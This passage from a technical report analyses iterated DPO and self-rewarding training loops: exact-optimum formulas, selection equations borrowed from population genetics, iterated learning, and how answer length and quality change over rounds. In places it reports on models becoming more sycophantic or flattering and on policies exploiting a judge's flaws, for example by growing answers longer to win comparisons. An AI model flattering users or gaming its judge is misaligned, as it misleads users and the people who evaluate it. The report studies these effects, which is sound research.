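As Chen, He and colleagues note, DPO's optimum generally has no such formula. The optimum exists and is unique, but it is defined only by an equation that the policy must satisfy. This case has a formula because data from two writers fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves an equivalent result for the case in which the reference model generates the chosen answers, as it does in continual training. When beta is 1, the new model's log-probabilities move beyond the reference's by as much as the reference's already differ from those of the model that generated the rejected answers. Won and colleagues tested this on toy policies that choose from a fixed list of options. They calculated which rejected answers should lead DPO to a given target, generated the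 pairs and trained on them. DPO converged to the target, and did so better than four other losses. The formula is therefore reliable when there are few options and training runs to completion.

### Self-play fine-tuning has a fixed target

The best-known loop of this type is self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, designed to improve a model without new preference labels. The chosen answer to each prompt comes from an existing dataset of good answers, and the latest model writes the rejected one. The latest model is also the starting point and the reference. With $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ as the distribution of the dataset's answers, the exact update is

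$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}}{\pi_t}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The update makes answers more likely if the model gives them less often than the dataset does, and less likely if it gives them more often. Once the model matches the dataset, chosen and rejected answers are statistically identical. Any change that lowers the loss on one pair then raises it at least as much on the same pair with the answers swapped, so the model stays where it is.

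The dataset gives the loop a fixed reference point. Suppose a trait appears in 10 per cent of the dataset's answers and 20 per cent of the model's. With beta at 2, each exact round halves the gap in log-odds, so the trait falls to 14 per cent, then 12, and continues towards 10. With beta at 1, it reaches 10 per cent in one round.

Chen, Deng and colleagues started with a seven-billion-parameter model that had already trained on the dataset. Over four rounds, its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with gains of 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points. One would expect gains to shrink near a fixed target, but part of the slowdown was deliberate. The team cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised beta from 0.1 to 5 for the final one. They describe the target as human data and accept that it limits the model's performance. However, the dialogues in their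 experiments came from OpenAI's models, so the limit was another model's style.

A fixed target can also mislead. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse SPIN as a game between a reward function trained to distinguish an expert's answers from the model's and a model trained to maximise that reward. They warn that some dataset answers are no better than the model's own, so training on those pairs teaches the model a difference that isn't an improvement, and that nothing in SPIN limits how large the implicit reward can become. Their alternative adds a penalty of strength $c$ on large rewards, which keeps the reward between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. One exact round could then change the log-odds between two answers by at most $2/(c\beta)$, but this doesn't limit the number of rounds.

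### A loop that prefers its own latest answers

None of these papers applies the formula to the loop in the trait experiments, so the calculations below are this report's own, not published results.

The latest model writes the chosen answers and the first model the rejected ones, so $p = \pi_t$ and $q = \pi_0$, and the exact updates are

$$\text{continual:}\quad \pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t\left(\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad\qquad \text{restarting:}\quad \pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_0\left(\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

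The only difference is the reference model. To follow a trait, suppose that there are just two possible answers, one with the trait and one without, and let $G_t$ be the log-odds of the trait in round $t$ minus its log-odds in the first model. The updates become

$$\text{continual:}\quad G_{t+1} = \left(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\right)G_t, \qquad\qquad \text{restarting:}\quad G_{t+1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,G_t.$$

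The continual multiplier is above 1 for every beta, so the trait always grows. The restarting multiplier is above 1 only if beta is below 1. With restarting, the trait holds steady when beta is exactly 1 and fades when beta is higher.

The table gives the probability of the trait when the first model shows it 10 per cent of the time and the seeded model, which has just received the trait, shows it 20 per cent of the time. Each sequence begins with the seeded model and continues for three rounds.

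| | Beta 0.5 | Beta 1 | Beta 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual | 20, 56, 99, 100% | 20, 36, 74, 99% | 20, 27, 41, 63% |
| Restarting | 20, 36, 74, 99% | 20, 20, 20, 20% | 20, 14, 12, 11% |

At a beta of 1, the odds in the seeded model are 2.25 times those in the first model. The continual loop squares that ratio each round, to about 5, then 26, then 657. The ratio grows faster than under the judge with fixed tastes, who multiplied the odds by 2.25 each round. In the continual loop, each round widens the difference between the two writers, and the next round trains on that wider difference.

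SPIN moves the model toward its dataset from either side, whereas this loop has no target and moves the model away from the first model. If the seeded model were identical to the first, $G$ would be zero and stay there, but any difference grows in whichever direction it starts. A model that showed the trait slightly less than the first model would therefore lose it altogether.

The formula also covers the variant in which the rejected answers come from the model one round older than the writer of the chosen answers. The update is then

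$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t\left(\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_{t-1}}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

so each round repeats the previous round's change in log-odds, multiplied by $1/\beta$. With beta at 1, the trait goes from 20 per cent to 36, 56 and 74. With beta at 2, the steps halve each time and the trait levels off at 36 per cent.

He and colleagues deliberately add a step of exactly this form to iterative DPO. It is a version of momentum, which speeds up optimisation by continuing in the direction of the last move. Their strength parameter $\alpha$ corresponds to $1/\beta$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, their theory shows the accumulated reward approaching $1/(1-\alpha)$ times its ordinary value. On a chat benchmark, two rounds with momentum achieved a win rate of 37.5 per cent, about the same as three rounds without it. Roe and colleagues' betas would correspond to strengths between 2.5 and 40, at which the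 accumulated reward would grow without limit if updates were exact. This fits their finding that the trait grew reliably in this variant too.

### Why most restarted runs stayed level

All of those betas are below 1, so the exact formula predicts growth in the restarted runs too, but most of them stayed level. Even at 0.4, the strongest penalty, it predicts that a trait at 20 per cent will rise to 46, then 95, then nearly 100. A weak implant does not explain the mismatch, because even if the seeded model showed the trait only 10.5 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent in the first model, the formula predicts 48 per cent after four restarted rounds at 0.4.

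The most likely explanation for the mismatch is that training stopped far short of the optimum. Each round made only a few updates to a small set of added weights, and the learning rate fell to a tenth of its starting value by the end of the round. The optimum is also farther away when beta is lower. For a trait that has risen from 10 to 20 per cent, a restarted round at a beta of 0.05 would have to multiply the trait's odds by about 11 million to reach the optimum.

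A smaller beta puts the optimal policy further from the reference but doesn't make the model move towards it faster. At the start of a round, the policy and the reference are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and beta only scales all the gradients by the same factor. AdamW, the optimiser Roe and colleagues used, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels that factor. Beta should therefore matter little until the model has moved some way from the reference. This may be why coherence collapsed only in runs that combined a small beta with many pairs.

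The effect of short training appears in the equations if $k$ replaces $1/\beta$, where $k$ is the multiple of the existing gap that a round actually adds to its starting model:

$$\text{continual:}\quad G_{t+1} = (1+k)\,G_t, \qquad\qquad \text{restarting:}\quad G_{t+1} = k\,G_t.$$

If a round achieves half the gap, $k$ is 0.5 and the trait follows the beta-2 column of the table, even if the actual beta is 0.1. The trait grows to 27, 41 and 63 per cent under continual training and fades to 14, 12 and 11 per cent under restarting. Any value of $k$ between 0 and 1 gives the same contrast, because a continual round only has to add something to the existing trait, while a restarted round has to recreate all of it from a model that never had it.

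SPIN offers separate evidence that real training stays far from the exact optimum. It used a beta of 0.1 for its first three rounds, at which exact updates would multiply the gap to the target by minus 9 each round. A trait at 20 per cent, with a target of 10, would drop below 0.01 per cent in one round and jump to almost 100 in the next. The model's scores instead improved steadily, even though it had trained for much longer than the trait models, with two passes over 50,000 pairs in the first round. Further passes over the same pairs brought modest gains, but never matched a second round with new answers.

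Part of the reason is that the formula assumes data where each pair of answers appears in both orders of preference, in the right proportions. Real answers are paragraphs long and almost never recur, so each pair appears in only one order. On such data, the loss keeps falling as the model separates the two answers further, and it has no finite optimum. In practice, a round ends when it reaches its set number of updates or when the pairs are so well separated that they hardly affect the weights. Whatever the chosen answers have in common carries over to new prompts, and no formula gives the size of that effect.

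The trait grew in only one restarted configuration, which partly supports this account because its constant learning rate and larger set of pairs both let each round move the model further. A limit on how far one round can move the first model would also explain why that growth soon stopped. The restarted runs with much higher learning rates are harder to explain, since they must have moved the weights a long way and still produced little of the trait. A few large, noisy steps may move a model far without bringing it closer to the optimum. Nobody has measured $k$ directly, and its value may change as the trait grows.

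The experiments left open whether the fresh weights or the fixed reference stopped the growth. On this account, it was probably the fresh weights at the betas used. Suppose a loop carried the latest weights forward but always penalised distance from the first model. With exact training, it would behave like restarting, because the optimum depends on the reference and not on the starting weights. With short training, each round would start at the current gap, $G_t$, and move some way towards the optimum at $G_t/\beta$. For any beta below 1, that optimum is larger than the current gap, so the trait would keep growing despite the fixed reference.

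If the judge's preferences stayed constant, the same fixed reference would stop the compounding. The optimum would be $\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$ in every round, so the model would approach it and then stop changing, even if each round started from the latest weights.

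## What decides whether a given trait grows or fades?

A trait tends to grow when the judge more often chooses answers that show it, and to fade when the judge more often rejects them. When the judge has no preference, the outcome depends more on the model's prior (the leanings it brings to a round of training), which makes some behaviours easier to learn and keep than others. Researchers have borrowed the equations for the judge's selection from population genetics, and those for the prior from models of how languages change as each generation learns from the last.

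### Selection

In evolutionary biology, the Price equation splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

$$\Delta\bar z \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} \;+\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,w\,\Delta z\,]}{\bar w}.$$

In a training loop, the population is the set of answers the model has just written. $z$ is how strongly an answer shows the trait, $w$ is the weight the answer gets in training, and a bar marks an average over all the answers. If a judge keeps some answers and discards the rest, $w$ is 1 or 0, and the first part is the average trait score of the kept answers minus the average of all of them. In the second part, $\Delta z$ is the change in trait score from an answer to what the model writes after learning from it, so this part covers whatever training itself adds or loses.

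The breeder's equation, $R = h^2 S$, is a simpler rule for forecasting. The selection differential, $S$, is the first term of the Price equation. $R$ is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next, and the heritability, $h^2$, is the share of $S$ that passes to the next generation. If a model's answers average 50 on a flattery score, the kept answers average 60 and the next model's answers average 56, then $S$ is $60 - 50 = 10$, $R$ is $56 - 50 = 6$ and $h^2$ is $6/10 = 0.6$.

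The selection differential is large only if the answers differ in the trait and the judge's choices follow that difference. In 2026 a researcher tested how far this goes in a five-week project with two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, after fine-tuning them to favour risky gambles or insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge compared each one with an alternative answer and kept the two it liked best, and the model trained to imitate those two. The forecast for each round was

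$$\text{average of kept answers} - \text{average of all answers} \;\approx\; \text{spread} \times \text{agreement}.$$

Spread is the standard deviation of the trait scores among the answers to one prompt, and agreement is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. There is also a third factor, which depends on how selective the judge is, but it is close to 1 when the judge keeps the top third of the answers.

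Suppose half of the answers to each prompt take the risky gamble. If risky answers count as 1 and safe ones as 0, the spread is 0.5. With an agreement of 0.3, 65 per cent of the kept answers are risky, 15 points more than in the whole batch. If the next model matches the kept answers, its spread is 0.48, and the same agreement adds another 14 points. The two rounds after that add 12 and 8. By then almost every answer is risky, so selection can add little more. The spread is also zero for a trait that none of the answers shows, so selection cannot make that trait grow, however strongly the judge favours it.

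Over 367 rounds, spread times agreement accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the judge's effect ($R^2 = 0.80$). This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the calculation uses the judge's own scores from the same round and so nearly restates the selection. Two other results are more informative. The next model's trait score differed from the average of the kept answers by 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an error of 0.128 for assuming no change. When the researcher ran the rule forward using only first-round measurements, it predicted the final score with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change.

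The researcher also intervened on each quantity, but only once. In one run, the answers had become so alike that the trait was stuck. Adding answers from the base model restored the spread, and the trait moved in the direction the judge favoured. In another run, where the trait had climbed near the top of the scale, the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always picked the least risky answers. This set agreement to −1, and the trait fell.

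Most of the remaining error came from changes in agreement, since a judge sees different answers in each round. In one group of runs that differed only by random seed, these changes made the trait grow in some runs and fade in others. The models were small, the loops were short, and the training was supervised fine-tuning on the kept answers. The researcher lists DPO and learned reward models as future work. The numbers probably won't carry over to DPO, even if the direction does. Supervised fine-tuning can do little more than make the model match the kept answers, whereas DPO also pushes it away from the rejected ones, and DPO's exact solution can lie far beyond anything in the data.

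For preference methods there is a matching theorem. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that one exact round of maximising a reward with a KL penalty changes the average of any trait $g$ by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

(Their beta is the inverse of the one here.) The formula is the selection part of the Price equation, with $e^{r/\beta}$ as the weight on each answer. When beta is large, the formula is roughly $\mathrm{Cov}(g,r)/\beta$, which is again spread times agreement, scaled by how much the rewards vary. DPO has the same exact solution when its data fit the Bradley–Terry model, so the formula applies to it too. Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction of change by drawing several answers to a prompt and keeping the one that a reward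 model scored highest. As they drew more answers, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model gave higher average scores to answers that endorsed a user's mistake, and fell on the other prompts.

The average reward can still give the wrong direction when beta is small or there are many rounds. Suppose plain answers have a reward of 0, while nine in ten flattering answers have a reward of −1 and the tenth has a reward of 3. Flattery is worse on average, and one round at a beta of 5 reduces it from 20 per cent of answers to 19. But the few high-reward flattering answers become more common with each round. If each round uses the previous model as its reference, flattery is still at 19 per cent after two rounds, but rises to 22 after three and 37 after five. A developer who stopped measuring after the second round would think the trait was fading.

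Ordinary preference data may select only very weakly for a given trait. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) studied models' stances on topics such as immigration and abortion. In two popular preference datasets, the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same stances, and training on them with DPO or two other methods hardly changed the models' own stances. The team then built pairs with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. When support was preferred, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's support for immigration by 53 percentage points. When opposition was preferred, the model moved only part of the way toward opposition.

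Bhatia and colleagues attribute the difference to DPO's anchoring to its reference model, which already leaned towards support. The rarity of the favoured trait may account for part of it. A preference that multiplies an answer's odds by nine raises its probability from 50 per cent to 90, but from 5 per cent only to 32.

### The model's prior

In iterated learning, a model of language change, each learner picks up a language from the previous learner's output and then produces the examples for the next. Small biases can have large effects in such a chain. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation with 300 generations of simple neural networks, which learned words like "all" and "most" more easily when their meanings followed a certain logical pattern. Words with that pattern emerged from random starting points.

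Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply the idea to language models. In their argument, a hypothesis $h$ is a general way of answering, such as "write long answers", and $P_0(h)$ is its prior probability. Each learner sees $m$ examples from its predecessor, adopts the hypothesis that is most probable given the prior and the examples, and writes new examples accordingly. When the examples represent the predecessor's answers well, the learner in generation $t$ in effect chooses the $h$ that maximises

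$$\frac{1}{m}\log P_0(h) \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{h_{t-1}}\,\|\,p_h\big),$$

where $p_h$ is the distribution of answers under $h$ and $h_{t-1}$ is the predecessor's hypothesis. The KL term is a penalty for fitting the predecessor's answers badly. Keeping $h_{t-1}$ makes it zero, so a learner moves to different behaviour only if that behaviour has a higher prior probability. The chain can therefore only climb, until it reaches a peak of the prior. A judge who rules out some hypotheses confines the climb to those that remain.

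When the number of examples $m$ is large, the prior's term shrinks, so the chain moves slowly or gets stuck.

The outcome also depends on how the learner chooses a hypothesis. If it draws one at random in proportion to its probability, instead of always taking the most probable one, the chain never settles on one hypothesis. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, note that such a chain acts as a Gibbs sampler, a standard method for drawing from a probability distribution. In the long run it reproduces the prior without exaggerating it, so a hypothesis with a prior probability of 60 per cent would hold in about 60 per cent of generations.

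Ren and colleagues also assume that fine-tuning resembles Bayesian learning, that the judge is a simple yes-or-no filter, and that every learner has the same prior. The last assumption holds when each round restarts from the first model, but not in continual training, where each round begins with leanings that the previous round has changed. If a Bayesian learner kept its updated beliefs and then learned from answers drawn from them, those beliefs would stay the same on average and drift only by chance. Ren and colleagues think a similar tendency in each learner is enough, and they saw the same pattern when GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 took turns.

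The study's clearest evidence comes from models whose weights never change. A model invented acronyms, then saw them as examples in the prompt for the next round. Acronyms that spell common words took over, reaching 93 per cent or more in four of five set-ups. When the researchers passed on only acronyms that were not common words, 22 to 50 per cent of the acronyms the model produced were still common words, so its prior counteracted the selection.

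The DPO experiment is harder to interpret. A seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote several answers to each prompt, another language model ranked them by helpfulness, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The answers grew longer as they won more comparisons. Ren and colleagues present this as a bias being amplified, but language models that act as judges tend to prefer long answers, so selection alone would explain it. When the researchers told the judge that it was laconic and preferred concise answers, length grew more slowly and the answers remained helpful. A stronger instruction made the answers much less helpful. The judge's preferences clearly affected length. Testing whether the policy's prior also contributed would require a judge with no length preference.

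### When the judge is indifferent

If the judge neither favours nor penalises a trait, selection alone should change it only by chance, and models that start with different levels of the trait should stay different. If the prior drives the change, they should all move towards the same level.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) come close to testing this in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. They trained LLaMA-2-7B for ten generations, each time restarting from the base model and using passages written by the previous generation, and measured how consistently similar meanings came with similar sentence structures. The measure fell from 0.41 to 0.31 with natural text and from 0.52 to 0.33 with artificially regular text. When they discarded a random 30 per cent of the passages, as an indifferent judge would, the measure ended at 0.33 with natural text, not statistically different from the result without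 a filter. When they discarded the 30 per cent that were least useful for tasks such as answering questions, it ended at 0.48.

The prior's influence is clearer in verbs. Without a filter, the share of regular forms rose from 0.62 to 0.87, as "wringed" replaced "wrung". With the usefulness filter, it still rose to 0.71, although the filter did not select for regular verbs.

The structure measure rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell, which would not happen in a chain that only climbs towards a peak. The sampling method also favoured common forms, because it made likely words likelier and cut off the least likely ones, in effect selecting outputs as a judge would. When Guo and colleagues strengthened this effect by lowering the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 0.5, regular verbs reached 0.92, compared with 0.81 at a temperature of 1.0. Some of what looks like the model's prior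 is therefore selection for outputs to which the model already assigns high probability. Africa and Mani's experiment is consistent with this, since sycophancy rose when models imitated their own most probable answers but not when they imitated unselected ones.

Iterated learning accounts fairly well for the imitation runs by Roe and colleagues, which had no judge. Most traits in those runs faded or held steady, and bliss lasted best when each round used hundreds of answers. The first model hardly ever talks like a mystic, so its prior pulls bliss down, and a larger number of answers per round, $m$, weakens that pull. Hopelessness fits less well, since it grew in most of the reruns that kept the same seed model. The prior might have a second peak at hopelessness that the seed model was already close to. But nobody has measured the prior separately from the outcome it is supposed to explain,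 so the theory can be made to fit either growth or decay after the fact.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on what DPO does when the preference data neither favour nor oppose a trait, in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They gave eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B different political leanings, from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic answers, and then trained each copy further on data that represented both parties' opinions equally. Under DPO, each copy stayed close to the leaning it already had, because DPO responds to the contrast within pairs and here the contrasts cancelled out. Supervised fine-tuning on an equally balanced set brought all the copies near an even split, because it imitates the mix in its data. The DPO result is what selection predicts at zero agreement, and it showed no sign of a pull back to the original model. However,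 the experiment used a single stage of training on supplied answers, so it could have missed a slow pull.

Liu and colleagues also used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several of the model's own answers against one another. For some of the starting models, no mix of opinions in the GRPO stage could restore an even split. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO loses its signal when most of the sampled answers agree, which is the zero-spread problem again. DPO on the model's own answers would have the same problem, which DPO on pairs supplied from outside avoids.

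A simple model shows how the two influences combine. As before, let $G_t$ be the trait's log-odds in round $t$ minus its log-odds in the first model. Suppose that the judge's choices add $s$ to this gap among the kept answers, and that a restarted model reproduces a fraction $\rho$ of the result:

$$G_{t+1} = \rho\,(G_t + s), \qquad \text{which settles at} \quad G^* = \frac{\rho\, s}{1-\rho}.$$

If the judge has no preference about the trait, $s$ is zero and the trait fades to its original level. If $\rho$ is 0.8 and $s$ is 0.4, a trait that the first model shows 10 per cent of the time settles at about 35 per cent. If the trait started above that level, it would fade even though the judge favours it. In a continual loop, nothing comparable pulls the model back to its starting point, so $\rho$ is close to 1 and the effect of a slight preference keeps accumulating.

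This fits the continual DPO runs. The prior alone would have kept lucky and bliss near the first model's level, but the preference pairs selected for both traits. Misalignment barely changed under the same rule. Perhaps the model's earlier safety training made it harder to shift the model towards reckless advice, or too few answers contained such advice for the pairs to favour it. Measuring the spread of the trait in each round would help distinguish these explanations.

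### Traits that move because of other traits

A trait can grow even if the judge has no opinion about it, as long as it tends to occur in the same answers as something the judge likes. Biologists call this a correlated response. For two traits, the standard equation, due to Russell Lande, is

$$\Delta \bar z_1 = C_{11}\,b_1 + C_{12}\,b_2,$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the strengths of selection on each trait in its own right, $C_{11}$ is the variance of trait 1, and $C_{12}$ is the covariance between the two. If the judge doesn't care about trait 1, $b_1$ is zero, but the second term remains. Fruit of Preterition's *Natural Selection*, a mathematical blog post, treats this and the Price equation as versions of one identity.

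Suppose a judge's preferences have a correlation of 0.8 with length, and flattery has a correlation of 0.5 with length because longer answers have more room for compliments. If the judge favours flattering answers only because they are longer, its preferences have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, with flattery. If flattery scores have a spread of 20 points, the kept answers are then 8 points more flattering than average. The effect disappears if the judge compares only answers of equal length. It also stops once all the answers are equally long, unless the judge by then favours flattery for some other reason.

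The judge can select for or against a trait only when answers to the same prompt differ in that trait. If a model flatters everyone who shares a poem and nobody who asks about tax, flattery may vary widely across its output, but the judge never gets to choose between a flattering and an unflattering answer to the same prompt.

Correlated responses could also explain why answers grew longer in the DPO experiment by Ren and colleagues, whose judge had instructions to reward helpfulness.

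Two traits may be linked inside the model without the link showing in its answers. In the OLMo 3 result from Blank and colleagues, for example, the chosen answers agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones, so spread times agreement would have predicted a small fall in sycophancy. Sycophancy instead rose sharply, apparently because learning to write like the larger model also brought along that model's habit of giving in to objections. This kind of change doesn't show in the training data, so a developer has to test the newly trained model to catch it.

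## What happens to length and quality over several rounds of DPO?

Answers usually get longer with each round of DPO, while quality tends to rise for two or three rounds and then stall or fall. How soon quality stops rising depends largely on the judge. A small model that scores its own answers may start getting worse after the first or second round, while a model with a better judge may still be improving after three.

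Most of the experiments measure quality with AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday prompts on which a GPT-4 model compares the tested model's answers with those from GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. Because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, the benchmark also gives the average answer length in characters and a length-controlled win rate that corrects for this bias. If a model's raw win rate rises while its length-controlled rate stays level, the model has mostly learned to write longer answers.

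### A fixed judge from outside

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained OpenChat-3.5, a seven-billion-parameter model, for three rounds. A fixed reward model, Starling-RM-34B, judged the answers. Other models wrote the answers for the first round, and the latest policy wrote them for the later rounds.

With ordinary DPO, the average answer grew from 1,376 characters to about 5,600, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. The raw win rate rose from 12.4 to 57.6 per cent and the length-controlled rate from 17.7 to 45.5. (One sentence in the paper gives the length-controlled rate as 12 per cent, but the results table gives 45.5, and 12 points is the gap between the two rates.) The model had improved, but its answers contained meaningless repetition. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, it won 22.1 per cent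 of comparisons after one round of DPO and 18.1 per cent after three.

The remedy was an extra term in the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big),$$

where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens and $\alpha$ is 0.02. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra term is 2, so the loss is already small and the pair has little effect on the weights. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the term is −2 and the pair has a large effect. At the start of a round, the second pair pushes the model about seven times as hard as the first.

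Liu, Zhou and colleagues applied this penalty from the second round onwards. After three rounds, the average answer had 2,045 characters, about the same as GPT-4's, and the length-controlled win rate had risen clearly in every round to reach 50.5 per cent. However, accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 73.7 per cent after the first round to 65.8 per cent after the third, while the reward model's average score for the training answers kept rising. The penalty controlled length, but the reward model evidently failed to detect other kinds of damage.

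Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, examined the preference pairs for the cause of the growth in length. They trained Mistral-7B for one round, using a small reward model called PairRM as the judge. After training, the model's answers averaged 1,623 characters when other models had written the answers in the pairs, and 2,198 when Mistral had written them. The chosen and rejected answers were also much more alike when Mistral had written both, scoring 0.86 on a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning, compared with 0.64 for the pairs from other models.

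Shen and colleagues suggest that the reward model struggles to rank such similar answers, and that DPO then forces the policy to separate them anyway. This explains why the labels would be noisy, but random noise would lengthen some answers and shorten others. A judge with a slight bias towards longer answers could turn this into a consistent increase in length, since length is one of the few ways two answers with the same content still differ.

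Their altered loss, AIPO, gives more weight to pairs on which the reference model already agrees with the judge. Let $\ell_\theta$ be the logarithm of the chosen answer's probability divided by the rejected one's under the policy, and $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the same quantity under the reference model. DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(\beta(\ell_\theta - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}))$, while AIPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_\theta - (1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\mathrm{ref}})\big) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

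Here $\alpha$ sets how much the reference model's agreement counts. The last term, with strength $\lambda$, keeps the chosen answers' probability from falling, which can happen under DPO as long as the rejected answers' probability falls faster. Long answers tend to have lower total probabilities because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. Agreement is therefore more common when the chosen answer is the shorter one, so AIPO acts partly as a length penalty.

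There is probably a price in variety. For data that fit the Bradley–Terry model, the first term alone has the exact optimum

$$\pi \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1+\alpha}\; e^{r/\beta}.$$

Raising the reference model's probabilities to a power above 1 makes likely answers even more likely, regardless of how the judge rates them, and each round repeats this effect. Benchmarks that score one answer per prompt wouldn't show it.

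AIPO slowed the growth in length but did not stop it. Its best Mistral-7B version averaged 2,423 characters, with a length-controlled win rate of 29.6 per cent. An earlier model, trained by iterated DPO with the same starting model, prompts and judge, averaged 2,736 characters and won 26.4 per cent. An AIPO version based on the stronger Llama-3-8B averaged 1,977 characters and won 46.2 per cent.

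The models in both papers are now outdated. Shen and colleagues found that stronger starting models generally had less trouble with length, while two versions of Mistral-7B had severe trouble. The later experiments below, from 2025 and 2026, still use models of three to seven billion parameters released in 2023 or 2024. None of these results is a good guide to how fast answers would lengthen in a large current model.

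### The model as its own judge

An outside judge costs money and may eventually be weaker than the model it scores. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) instead used one model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, to both write and score answers. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, then followed written instructions to score each one from 0 to 5, three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair.

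After initial training on human-written examples, the model went through two rounds of DPO. Its raw win rate rose from 9.9 per cent to 15.4 and then 20.4. It also became a slightly better judge, as the agreement between its scores and human rankings of held-out pairs rose from 78.7 per cent to 80.4 and then 81.7. None of the new training pairs taught judging, so Yuan and colleagues suggest that this skill improved along with the general ability to follow instructions.

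Average length rose from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552, so the second round added more than twice as much as the first. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the added length may explain part of the higher win rate. People who compared the answers also preferred the later models by growing margins, but they may favour long answers too. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little. The experiment stopped while the main scores were still rising, so it doesn't show where the gains would have ended, though Yuan and colleagues expected them to level off.

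Smaller models have done worse. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three rounds with Mistral-7B-Instruct as its own judge. The raw win rate rose from 16.1 to 28.4 per cent, but nearly all the lasting gain came from longer answers, which grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The length-controlled win rate rose from 23.5 to 26.7 per cent in the first round, then fell back to 24.0.

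A model trained with DPO can rate an answer in two ways: by writing a score when asked, and through the implicit reward it assigns to every answer. Zhou and colleagues compared the two in a self-rewarding loop that began from the base Mistral-7B model. The written scores and implicit rewards favoured different answers in 48 to 52 per cent of pairs, about as often as expected by chance. The written scores were the weaker of the two, and on a standard test of reward models they picked the right answer only about half the time.

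Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds from the basic Mistral-7B with four judges to find out how much the judge matters. The last method in the table trains the two internal judges to agree and uses DPO only on pairs on which they agree. It also includes a length penalty in the third round.

| Judge | Length-controlled win rate at the start and after each round (%) | Average length, start to end |
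|---|---|---|
| The model's written scores | 10.7, 12.6, 11.4, 10.7 | 965 to 1,192 |
| The model's implicit reward | 10.7, 10.4, 12.5, 14.2 | 952 to 1,390 |
| An outside reward model | 10.2, 12.1, 14.1, 15.9 | 945 to 1,291 |
| Both internal judges, trained to agree | 10.8, 14.5, 18.5, 24.9 | 953 to 1,941 |

When written scores served as the judge, the whole gain was lost by the third round, whereas the other three judges were still producing gains. Answers grew longer in every run, and they grew most with the most successful method, so length and real improvement can rise together. When that method started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, the length-controlled rate rose from 22.1 to 28.8 per cent in the first round and to 34.8 per cent in the second, but the third round added only 0.2 points.

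Other researchers have tried to improve the judge directly. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that stops improving limits the quality of feedback and leads the policy to exploit the judge's flaws. Meta-Rewarding, which the survey describes, therefore has the model grade its own judgements too, and trains on those grades. Shen and colleagues list a length-controlled win rate of 39.4 per cent for Meta-Rewarding on Llama-3-8B, compared with 34.9 per cent for plain self-rewarding, with responses of almost equal length. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of mathematical reasoning, where scoring whole answers had brought little progress.

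### How a judge's error enters the next round

If a judge wrongly prefers flowery answers, DPO trains the model to produce more of them in the next round. When the model judges itself, this training also changes the judge, which may then prefer flowery answers more strongly.

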